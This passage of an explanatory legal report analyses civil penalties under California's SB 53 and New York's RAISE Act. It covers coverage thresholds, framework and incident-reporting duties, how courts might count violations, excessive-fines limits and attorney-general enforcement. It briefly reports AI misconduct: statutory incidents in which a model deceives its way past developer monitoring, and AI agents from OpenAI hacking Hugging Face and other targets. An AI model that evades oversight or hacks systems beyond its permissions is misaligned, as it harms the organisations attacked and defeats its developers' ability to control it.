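# Civil penalties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

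## What do the two laws require, and whom do they bind?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that December and rewrote it in March 2026. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that fails to do so risks a civil penalty, which is money a court in a civil case orders it to pay to the state, separate from any damages for victims. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

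Neither legislature told developers how safe a model has to be. Staff of the California State Assembly wrote in a committee analysis that the state's bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the policy report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies then check their claims. A developer can therefore owe a penalty for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise, but if its model caused a disaster, it would owe nothing under these clauses for the disaster itself.

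### Which models and which companies

The two laws share their main definitions. They are worded the same way in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California act, and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many different tasks. It is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A developer that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a base model and another 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model.

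A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or has begun to, so a developer can qualify well before releasing a model. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so Google DeepMind's total, for example, includes the revenue of its parent, Alphabet.

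Only large frontier developers can face the million-dollar penalties. A startup with little revenue that trained a frontier model on investors' money would still have duties under both laws, but neither state's attorney general could use the penalty clauses against it.

Probably fewer than ten companies qualify. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article puts the compute threshold several orders of magnitude above any current model. That is hard to reconcile with its count, because a company must have trained or begun training a model above the threshold to be a frontier developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts already placed a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and it expected other major labs to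 cross it soon.

The companies' own conduct fits Carnegie's account better. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), posted two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic treated itself as covered. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Those five plus Microsoft make a reasonable working list of covered companies, although publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company meets both thresholds. New York should eventually supply a firmer list, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and requires the state to publish the names of those that have filed.

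The definitions that determine whom California's law covers may also change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update them.

The laws also differ in smaller ways on geography and academic research. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a test that any widely available chatbot would presumably meet. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI. SB 53 has neither provision. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, reads the absence of a territorial limit as a sign that California's law may reach developers based elsewhere.

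### The duties

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Both laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

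| Duty | Who must comply | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes public within 30 days | Same |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | By the time of deployment | Same |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days | 72 hours |
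| Report incidents that pose imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times | At all times |
| Make no false statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers | At all times | At all times |
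| File a disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | No such duty | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes |

The other requirements depend on the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it deals with ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The developer must then "implement" and "comply with" the framework. California requires it to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while New York, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The policy analyst Justine Gluck, in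 *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thinks the different verb may have no practical effect, though it could suggest that New York expects more about actual operations. In both states the developer chooses most of the framework's content, and it is less likely to violate its commitments if they are vague.

The transparency report that both laws require for each new or substantially modified frontier model is a lighter task. Every frontier developer must give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the "system card" or "model card",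 the technical description that AI companies commonly release with a model. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Incident reporting has a narrower reach than its name suggests. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

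- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

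Only the deception item applies where nobody has yet been harmed. Gluck's chart adds loss of property to the item on loss of control, but neither enacted definition contains those words. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold.

The reporting deadlines also start at different points. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't easily extend the New York deadline by delaying a formal finding. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require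 the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Each state may also accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule and then breaks it has violated the state law.

No frontier developer may make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith does not violate the ban, even if it turns out to be wrong.

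### Who receives the reports

In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster-response agency. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where developers submit incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents there. An earlier version of the bill sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators changed the recipient to OES before passage. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger to the public. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

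OES can review what it receives and pass it to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The act gives it no power to sue and does not require it to tell the attorney general when a report is late or missing.

New York gave the equivalent job to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office must consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general. It can also write rules, including ones that add reporting or publication requirements, whereas California's agencies can mostly only recommend that the legislature change the law.

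The DFS office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a company that fails to file its disclosure statement or leaves false information in it, and it can recover unpaid fees. The attorney general handles the much larger penalties for breaking the safety duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, also credits DFS with broad "enforcement authority", a phrase that can mislead readers about this division.

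Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so the public will see little of them. Starting January 1, 2027, OES must issue an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The DFS office must do the same starting January 1, 2028.

### When the laws took effect

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its main duties have applied since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

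New York's dates are more complicated. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed it on the condition that legislators would change it. In this practice, which New Yorkers call a chapter amendment, the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, signs the original bill, and relies on the legislature to pass the changes afterward. Such changes can be as small as technical adjustments, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In this case, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the whole article that the December law added and replaces it with one much closer to California's law, with far lower penalties.

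Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. The original bill had set that date as the ninetieth day after it became law, which fell about a week before Hochul signed the amendment. As of early December 2026, only California's duties are in force. Descriptions of the RAISE Act based on the 2025 text are out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law.

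### Who may go to court

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. New York's penalty clause, *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), also names the state's attorney general, and it adds that the act creates no private right of action, which means it gives ordinary people and companies no right to sue over a violation.

Both acts state that their duties add to existing law and do not limit any rights or remedies under it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) reproduces New York's version. In California, the most relevant existing law is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff might argue that a developer's violation of SB 53 is also an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

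## What can a violation cost, and how would a court count violations?

SB 53's two-sentence penalty clause, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), makes a large frontier developer "subject to a civil penalty" if it fails in any of four ways. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation" and is capped at $1 million "per violation". Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

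New York's clause, section 1427 in the New York State Senate's online code, covers the same four failures in almost the same words. It caps the penalty at $1 million for "a first violation" and $3 million for each "subsequent violation". New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused a harm. Both clauses set a maximum penalty but no minimum, so a court that found a violation could order a token payment.

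Both laws cap the penalty for a single violation, but the most a developer can owe in one lawsuit is unclear because neither legislature explained what counts as one violation.

### The four failures

A developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the law requires. In California, the documents are the framework and its revisions, the transparency reports, and the summaries of risk from internal use. Because the document must be "compliant", a transparency report that leaves out the results of the risk assessments would presumably violate the law just as a missing one would.

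The DFS office can add to New York's list of required documents by rule. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the additions could include information that a developer would supply after an incident. A document required this way would probably count as one required "under this article". If so, the office could extend the attorney general's penalty to more documents without new legislation.

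The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not limit its ban on false statements to any type of publication, so a false statement in a blog post or a press interview could also lead to a penalty.

A developer also owes a penalty if it fails to report an incident "as required", which includes meeting the deadline. In California, a complete and accurate report is still a violation if it arrives on the sixteenth day after discovery. The penalties have a small gap for developers that choose to follow a federal reporting rule instead. Breaking that rule violates state law in California and under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, but the penalty clauses cover only the four listed failures. Missing a federal deadline would presumably count as failing to report, while breaking some other part of the federal rule might carry no penalty.

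The last failure is not complying with one's own framework. This is the part of the clause that covers how a company handles its models, for example when it skips a promised evaluation or releases a model without a promised safeguard. The ban on false statements covers only "materially" false ones, but the framework requirement has no such qualifier, so even a trivial departure is technically a violation. The court would have to take that triviality into account when setting the penalty.

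One episode can fit several of these descriptions. Suppose a developer skips a promised test and then writes in its transparency report that it ran the test. The developer has failed to follow its framework, made a false statement and arguably published a non-compliant document.

### What carries no such penalty

Neither clause covers harm in itself or breaches by smaller frontier developers. A death or injury still matters indirectly, because it can make an event a reportable incident and could make a failure to report it more severe.

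Even for the largest developers, a few duties are not on the list of violations that carry a penalty. A developer that skips the yearly review of its framework hasn't necessarily failed to publish anything, so the penalty would apply only if the framework itself promised the review. The same is true of the duty to keep unredacted text for five years. The million-dollar penalty also does not cover California's whistleblower protections, which are in the Labor Code and have their own remedies.

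### Good faith and intent

The exception for false statements protects a developer only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. An executive who sincerely repeats a safety claim that nobody at the company has checked may not be acting reasonably. Neither legislature specified which side has to prove good faith.

The exception applies only to statements, so it doesn't protect a developer that honestly forgot a transparency report or misread a deadline. On the text alone, neither penalty clause requires the attorney general to show that the developer acted knowingly or even carelessly, only that the document was missing.

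California courts have accepted penalties for careless falsehoods. In *People v. Superior Court (Forest E. Olson, Inc.)* (1979), the California Court of Appeal considered a real estate company's advertisements that exaggerated how fast it sold homes. The company blamed an internal mix-up and argued that the state could penalize only knowing or reckless falsehoods. The court disagreed because careless falsehoods cause consumers the same injury and because knowledge would often be too hard to prove. SB 53's exception leads to a similar standard for statements, since it protects only speakers who are both honest and careful. However, the case concerned ordinary advertising, which has weaker free-speech protection than other speech, and some of a company's public statements about catastrophic risk may not count as advertising.

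### New York's $1,000-a-day penalty

The DFS office's daily penalty over disclosure statements, in section 1428 of New York's code, is much smaller than the attorney general's. At $1,000 a day, a company would owe $30,000 for a month's delay and $365,000 for a year's. It would have to delay for 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to owe $1 million.

The daily penalty comes "in addition to any other penalty", so the attorney general might be able to sue over the same missing statement. The law firm Wiley takes that view in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), which includes the disclosure statement among the documents that section 1427 covers. A developer could object that section 1427 refers to documents a company must "publish or transmit", while section 1428 requires it to have a statement "filed". Wiley's reading seems better, since a company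 can hardly file a statement with an office without transmitting it. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, but the act doesn't define that term.

### Counting by the day

Legislatures can specify in advance how to count violations, as California's did in the California AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosures in AI-generated content. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.4* (2025), a violation of that act carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as "a discrete violation". Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the same daily count. Legislators amended that section in 2025, the year they passed SB 53, but put no daily wording in SB 53. In New York, section 1428 sets a penalty of $1,000 "for each day", while section 1427, immediately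 before it, has no such phrase.

A developer would argue that these differences were deliberate. It could cite *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), a California Supreme Court case about free cigarette samples. The court held that judges should normally infer that legislators meant different things when they used materially different language in related provisions.

The attorney general could respond by citing the same decision, in which the court also held that judges must read a civil statute broadly if its purpose is to protect the public. SB 53 also includes an instruction to interpret it liberally. California judges have counted violations by the day even under statutes with no per-day wording, as the Overstock case below shows. The lack of such wording in SB 53 and the RAISE Act makes a daily count less likely in either state but doesn't rule it out.

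### How California courts have counted

Most of the useful decisions apply California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) or its companion, the False Advertising Law, which bans untrue or misleading advertising. Each law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation and leaves judges to decide what counts as a violation.

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *People v. Superior Court* (1973), which lawyers call *Jayhill* after one of the defendants. The attorney general had sued companies that sold encyclopedias door to door, seeking $2,500 for every misrepresentation. Jayhill's salespeople had allegedly made at least 25 to each customer, so the company would have owed at least $62,500 per customer. The court thought it unreasonable to assume that legislators had intended so large a penalty for soliciting one person. It instead counted one violation per person solicited, with a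 maximum penalty of $2,500 each.

Violations are harder to count for a newspaper advertisement, because nobody knows how many people read it. In the Olson case, the trial judge allowed one violation of each law for each of eight publications, for a maximum of $40,000. Prosecutors wanted to use the newspapers' circulation. The California Court of Appeal calculated that one false advertisement in the *Los Angeles Times*, with more than a million copies, could then cost over $2.5 billion under each law. The court rejected both methods. It held that one publication was at least one violation, and that each person who read the advertisement or responded to it added another. It reasoned that this count would have some relation to what the advertiser stood to gain.

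In *People v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld a $6,828,000 penalty against an online retailer that had shown shoppers inflated comparison prices for years. The trial judge considered counting violations by the number of Californians who saw the pages, the number of sales made through them, or the number of days on which the company broke the law. He chose days, partly because the other two methods would have produced penalties of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. For the period up to October 2008, he imposed $3,500 a day: $1,000 for each of three misleading ways of setting prices and $500 for poor internal controls. After the company improved its checks, he imposed $2,000 a day until trial.

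Counts can also run into the hundreds of thousands. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a California trial court found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law in the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and penalties of $1,250 each came to nearly $344 million. The company objected to counting each conversation between a sales representative and a doctor as a separate violation, according to the *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The California Court of Appeal removed the penalties for sales visits, company-sponsored meals and health fairs, but NAAG explains that it did so because the state had failed to prove that the oral statements were likely to deceive. Konnath (2022) reported in *J&J Unit Trims Mesh False Ad Loss To $302M On Appeal* that about $302 million remained.

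A court that counts many violations may set a small penalty for each. The law firm Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC* (2024) summarizes a case against a private university in which the trial court set the penalty at $9 per misleading sales call. The total was still $22 million, although the appeal court found that some of the calls should not have been counted.

### Would those methods carry over?

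A California judge with no earlier SB 53 case to follow would probably start with decisions on how to count violations under the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. SB 53 is in the same code as those laws, also caps penalties per violation, and has a similar ban on misleading statements.

But SB 53's cap is 400 times as high. If 1,000 people read a false safety statement on a company's website and the court counted each reader as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. The courts in *Jayhill* and the Olson case rejected counts that led to totals they thought no legislature could have intended, and a court would very likely reject this one too.

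In the older cases, courts also counted the people a seller had deceived or tried to deceive. Most SB 53 failures have no comparable audience. For example, an incident report that never reached OES didn't mislead any customers. The Overstock judge counted days because that produced a lower total than counting viewers or sales. Under SB 53, counting days would usually produce a far higher total than counting acts, so his decision is weak support for a prosecutor who wants to multiply $1 million by the number of days of delay.

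A court would therefore most likely count each act as one violation, whether a missing document, a late report or a false statement, but some cases would still be difficult. Following *Jayhill*, a court might count a transparency report with five false claims as one violation, but five separate posts repeating one false claim as five. A late incident report violates the reporting duty and, if the developer's framework promises prompt reporting, the framework as well. *Jayhill* offers some support for not penalizing the same lapse twice, but neither penalty clause forbids a second penalty. A developer that skips the same promised test on three models may have broken its framework once or three times.

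New York judges don't have to follow any of these California decisions, though they could find them persuasive.

### When is a violation "subsequent"?

New York's higher cap applies to each "subsequent" violation, which could mean any violation after the first. The attorney general could then seek, in a single lawsuit, up to $1 million for the earliest violation and up to $3 million for each of the others. The word could also mean a violation that follows a court judgment on an earlier one. Every violation in a developer's first case would then be capped at $1 million.

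The text favors the first reading. Section 1427 has no reference to an earlier judgment, finding or warning, and legislators could easily have added one. A developer would reply that penalties rise for repeat offenders because the earlier case put them on notice, and that a company with no earlier case against it has had no such notice.

In the R.J. Reynolds case, a California court applied a similar scale within a single lawsuit. The company gave away cigarettes at six public events in 1999. The statute set a penalty of at least $200 for the first violation, $500 for the second and $1,000 for each one after that. According to the California Supreme Court, the trial judge restarted this scale at each event. He raised the penalty for the second violation without waiting for a judgment on the first. The fine came to $14,826,200, which is what the scale yields if each of the 14,834 people who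 took cigarettes counts as one violation. The Supreme Court later reversed the fine because it might have been excessive, not because the judge had used the scale.

That judge also restarted the scale at each event. A New York developer could similarly argue that each duty has its own "first" violation, so a late incident report and a missing transparency report would both count as first violations. Section 1427 doesn't clearly support this, because it covers all four failures in one sentence with a single scale.

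### What "severity" could mean

Both legislatures told courts to set the penalty according to the severity of the violation, and neither listed any factors. The New York Legislature's *New York § 1422* (2026), an online copy of the law's repealed first version, already tied the penalty to severity but set a much higher cap.

The False Advertising Law gives judges more guidance. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* directs them to consider factors including the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was willful, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth. The California Court of Appeal quoted the full list in the Overstock case.

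A court could borrow most of those factors for SB 53. Concealing a dangerous capability in a report is more severe than leaving out the list of supported languages. A six-month delay is worse than a one-day delay, so a judge could account for time without counting each day as a violation. Deliberate concealment is worse than a clerical error. Whether anyone was hurt would probably matter too. In New York, section 1427 allows a developer to respond by pointing to another cause of the harm.

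SB 53 gives a court less clear grounds to consider a developer's wealth, because it refers to the severity "of the violation", which describes the act and not the company that committed it. A developer could argue that a judge may not raise its penalty just because it is rich. The attorney general could answer that a court can't judge what will deter a company without looking at its size. In the Overstock case, the trial judge considered deterrence and the company's ability to pay, but the statute in that case required him to consider its finances.

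### The constitutional limit

A penalty that fits the statute can still be unconstitutional. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and the limit applies to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. California's constitution has its own ban. In the R.J. Reynolds case, the California Supreme Court treated proportionality as the central test and listed four considerations:

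- how blameworthy the defendant was
- how the penalty compares with the harm
- what penalties similar statutes impose
- whether the defendant can pay

The tobacco company had posted guards to keep minors out of its booths, and it gave cigarettes only to people who proved they were smokers and at least 21. It had still broken the law, because minors could attend the events themselves. The California Supreme Court held that ignorance of the law was no defense to the violation but that good or bad faith was relevant to the size of the fine. It sent the case back for findings on whether the company had honestly believed its conduct was legal. It also wanted to know whether the attorney general had delayed telling the company about the problem so that penalties would accumulate.

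The fourth consideration, ability to pay, gives a covered AI developer little protection, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue can usually pay a few million dollars. The developer would have stronger arguments under the second and third. It could argue that a late document hurt nobody, and that $1 million is far above the $5,000 penalty in the neighboring California AI law. The state would answer that the reports concern risks of mass death and that New York set a similar cap for the same conduct. In Overstock, the court upheld a $6.8 million penalty under the same four-part test, partly because the conduct was persistent and willful and the company could afford to pay.

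The defense gets stronger as the number of violations rises, so a daily count would be the most vulnerable to it. An attorney general who knew about a missing framework and waited a year to object would give a court reason to ask the same question that was raised about the cigarettes. Overstock made a similar complaint about delay and lost. The California Court of Appeal held that the company had raised the point too late, and added that Overstock had known of the investigation since 2007 and chose to continue.

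### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model without a transparency report, publishes its framework 30 days late, reports one incident after the deadline and makes one false statement about its safeguards. Assume the failures are separate, the good-faith exception doesn't apply, and the developer has never faced a judgment under either law.

| How the court counts | California | New York, if "subsequent" requires an earlier judgment | New York, if "subsequent" means later in time |
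|---|---|---|---|
| Each act once (4 violations) | $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each day of the framework's delay separately (33 violations) | $33 million | $33 million | $97 million |

In the first row, California's maximum is $4 million, or $1 million for each of the four violations. New York's is also $4 million if all four count as first violations. If only the earliest does, the maximum for each of the other three is $3 million, which brings the total to $10 million.

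In the second row, the late framework counts as 30 violations instead of one, and the other three failures bring the total to 33. New York's highest figure is $1 million for the first violation plus $3 million for each of the other 32. If the court also counted each day the transparency report was missing, and it had been missing for 100 days, there would be 132 violations, with a maximum of $132 million in California and $394 million under the harsher reading of New York's law.

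A court could order much less than the maximum. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the trial judge imposed half of the statutory maximum for each violation. The same proportion in California would be $2 million if violations were counted by act. From January 2027, a developer could face penalties in both states for the same conduct. If both states counted by act, the combined maximum would be $8 million or $14 million, depending on how New York's courts read "subsequent".

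## How would an attorney general bring a case, and how could a developer resist it?

A developer pays none of these sums unless the state's attorney general, an elected official with many other laws to enforce, decides to sue. California lets only the attorney general bring the penalty case, so a district attorney or an OES official who finds a violation can only pass the evidence to that office. New York's clause lacks the word "only", but it names no other plaintiff for the large penalties. Neither penalty clause requires the attorney general to investigate a complaint or explain a decision to drop one.

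### How a violation could come to light

Missing documents are the easiest violations to find, because anyone can check a company's website for a transparency report when it releases a model. Readers can also compare the report with the company's framework. If the company promised outside testing before every release in its framework but lists no outside tester in the report, it may have broken that promise. Journalists and groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies' safety practices, can make these checks and send what they find to the attorney general.

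Events inside a company are harder to see. OES and its New York counterpart must review the incident reports that developers file, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public. The sharing clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers incident reports and employee reports, but not the summaries of risk from internal use, which OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the DFS office may share both incident reports and these summaries with other government bodies. New York's attorney general therefore has a clearer way to obtain evidence about risky internal use.

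Employees may be the best source of information about violations that leave no public trace. SB 53 protects some California employees who go to the attorney general, and they need only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other California employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, and New York employees can rely on New York's.

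California also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give an employee who files a report monthly updates, and must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Those records could help the state show what executives knew and when. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give a first idea of how often employees make such reports.

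Neither law provides for routine audits, inspections or government testing of models. Legislators removed independent safety audits from SB 53 before passing it, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, Jenner & Block, 2025). In New York, *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the DFS office add reporting duties by rule, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to partly make up for the lack of audits and inspections, but the power probably doesn't allow it to send auditors into a company.

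Without audits, the chance of detection depends heavily on the kind of violation:

| Failure | Who might notice | Evidence the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing framework or transparency report | Anyone who checks the website | The date the duty began and proof that the law covers the developer |
| Missing summary of internal-use risk | OES or DFS | The reporting schedule and any assessments the developer made |
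| Unreported incident | A victim, an employee or an outside security researcher | Logs showing what happened and when the developer learned of it |
| False statement about risk | An employee, or sometimes an outside tester | Internal test results and messages |
| Broken framework promise | An employee, or a reader if the transparency report reveals the gap | Test records and release approvals |

Outsiders can't see most of the violations that bear most directly on safety, such as a skipped test or a concealed incident. The policy report by Ziosi and others, published a year after SB 53 passed, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

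### From subpoena to judgment

An attorney general can demand documents before suing. This power has to come from general law, because neither penalty clause mentions subpoenas. California's Government Code lets heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue investigative subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows subpoenas in investigations of repeated or persistent illegality in business.

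A New York developer might object that legislators name these powers when they want them to apply, and that section 1427 doesn't mention section 63(12), injunctions or subpoenas. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 863* reproduces a clause from another article of the same code that names all three. The objection looks weak, because section 63(12) already covers illegal business conduct in general and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. It would be stronger if the state suspected a single lapse, which may not count as "repeated" or "persistent".

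Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its chatbot's users, and the company promised to respond "constructively", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). An attorney general can also start with a cease-and-desist letter, as California's Rob Bonta did in January 2026 when he wrote to Elon Musk's company xAI about sexualized images made by its chatbot, Grok.

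A subpoena is especially useful under these laws because developers must keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years. A developer can object that a demand is too broad or covers privileged legal advice, and a court may have to settle the dispute. A developer can also hand over very little, as California alleges OpenAI did during an investigation of hacks by its AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

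California's attorney general could lose an SB 53 case by filing too late. SB 53 contains no deadline for suing, and the state's Code of Civil Procedure generally allows one year for an action to recover a penalty owed to the state. A court might start that year only when the state could have discovered the violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify when it begins. Claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) have a four-year limit, which gives the attorney general a reason to add one to the complaint. A UCL claim can also lead to an injunction, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. New York's general limit for statutory penalties is three years.

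The complaint would identify the defendant, the duty it broke and each alleged violation. The state would ordinarily have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning its account is more likely true than not. It would first have to show that the defendant is a large frontier developer. Revenue is usually easy to establish, but companies often keep their training compute secret. A company that has published a framework under SB 53 or filed a disclosure statement in New York would find it awkward to deny that the law covers it.

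The rest of what an attorney general must prove depends on the violation. Proving that a developer failed to publish a transparency report takes little more than the model's release date. For an unreported incident, the attorney general must prove that the event met one of the four narrow definitions and, in California, that the developer discovered it more than 15 days earlier.

Either side may prefer to settle. California's attorney general often ends consumer cases with a negotiated judgment. New York's attorney general can accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop the conduct. A settlement can include terms that the penalty clauses don't authorize a court to impose, such as outside audits or regular reports to the state. New York developers have another reason to settle without admitting a violation, because a court might decide that the $3 million cap applies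 only after an earlier judgment. Neither penalty clause gives a company a set period to fix a problem before the state sues.

### How much capacity each office has

In November 2025, Cease and colleagues reported that Bonta's office planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. In early 2026, Bonta told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that he was "beefing up" the office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". State legislators were then considering a bill to require such a program. Neither account gives the program's headcount or budget.

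The OpenAI lawsuit gives a rough idea of the staff a large case needs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta on its first page. An SB 53 case over a missing document would need far fewer people. A case about whether a company properly tested a model for biological weapons risk would also need technical experts who can read the results, and the companies under investigation compete to hire the same experts. SB 53 doesn't charge developers a fee to fund this work.

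Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large frontier developers share the DFS office's costs of administering the RAISE Act. The fee appears to cover only DFS's administration, not lawsuits by the attorney general. Each developer must also name three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions from DFS and other government bodies. The attorney general's lawyers could use that contact too.

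By January 1, 2027, the DFS office needs a form for disclosure statements, a system for receiving incident reports and a confidential channel for risk summaries. It is unclear how much of this the office has finished. The office may also write rules, though the act's main duties don't depend on them. New York's attorney general can't bring a RAISE Act case before that date, so for now California's experience in 2026 is the only guide.

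### Defenses based on the statutes

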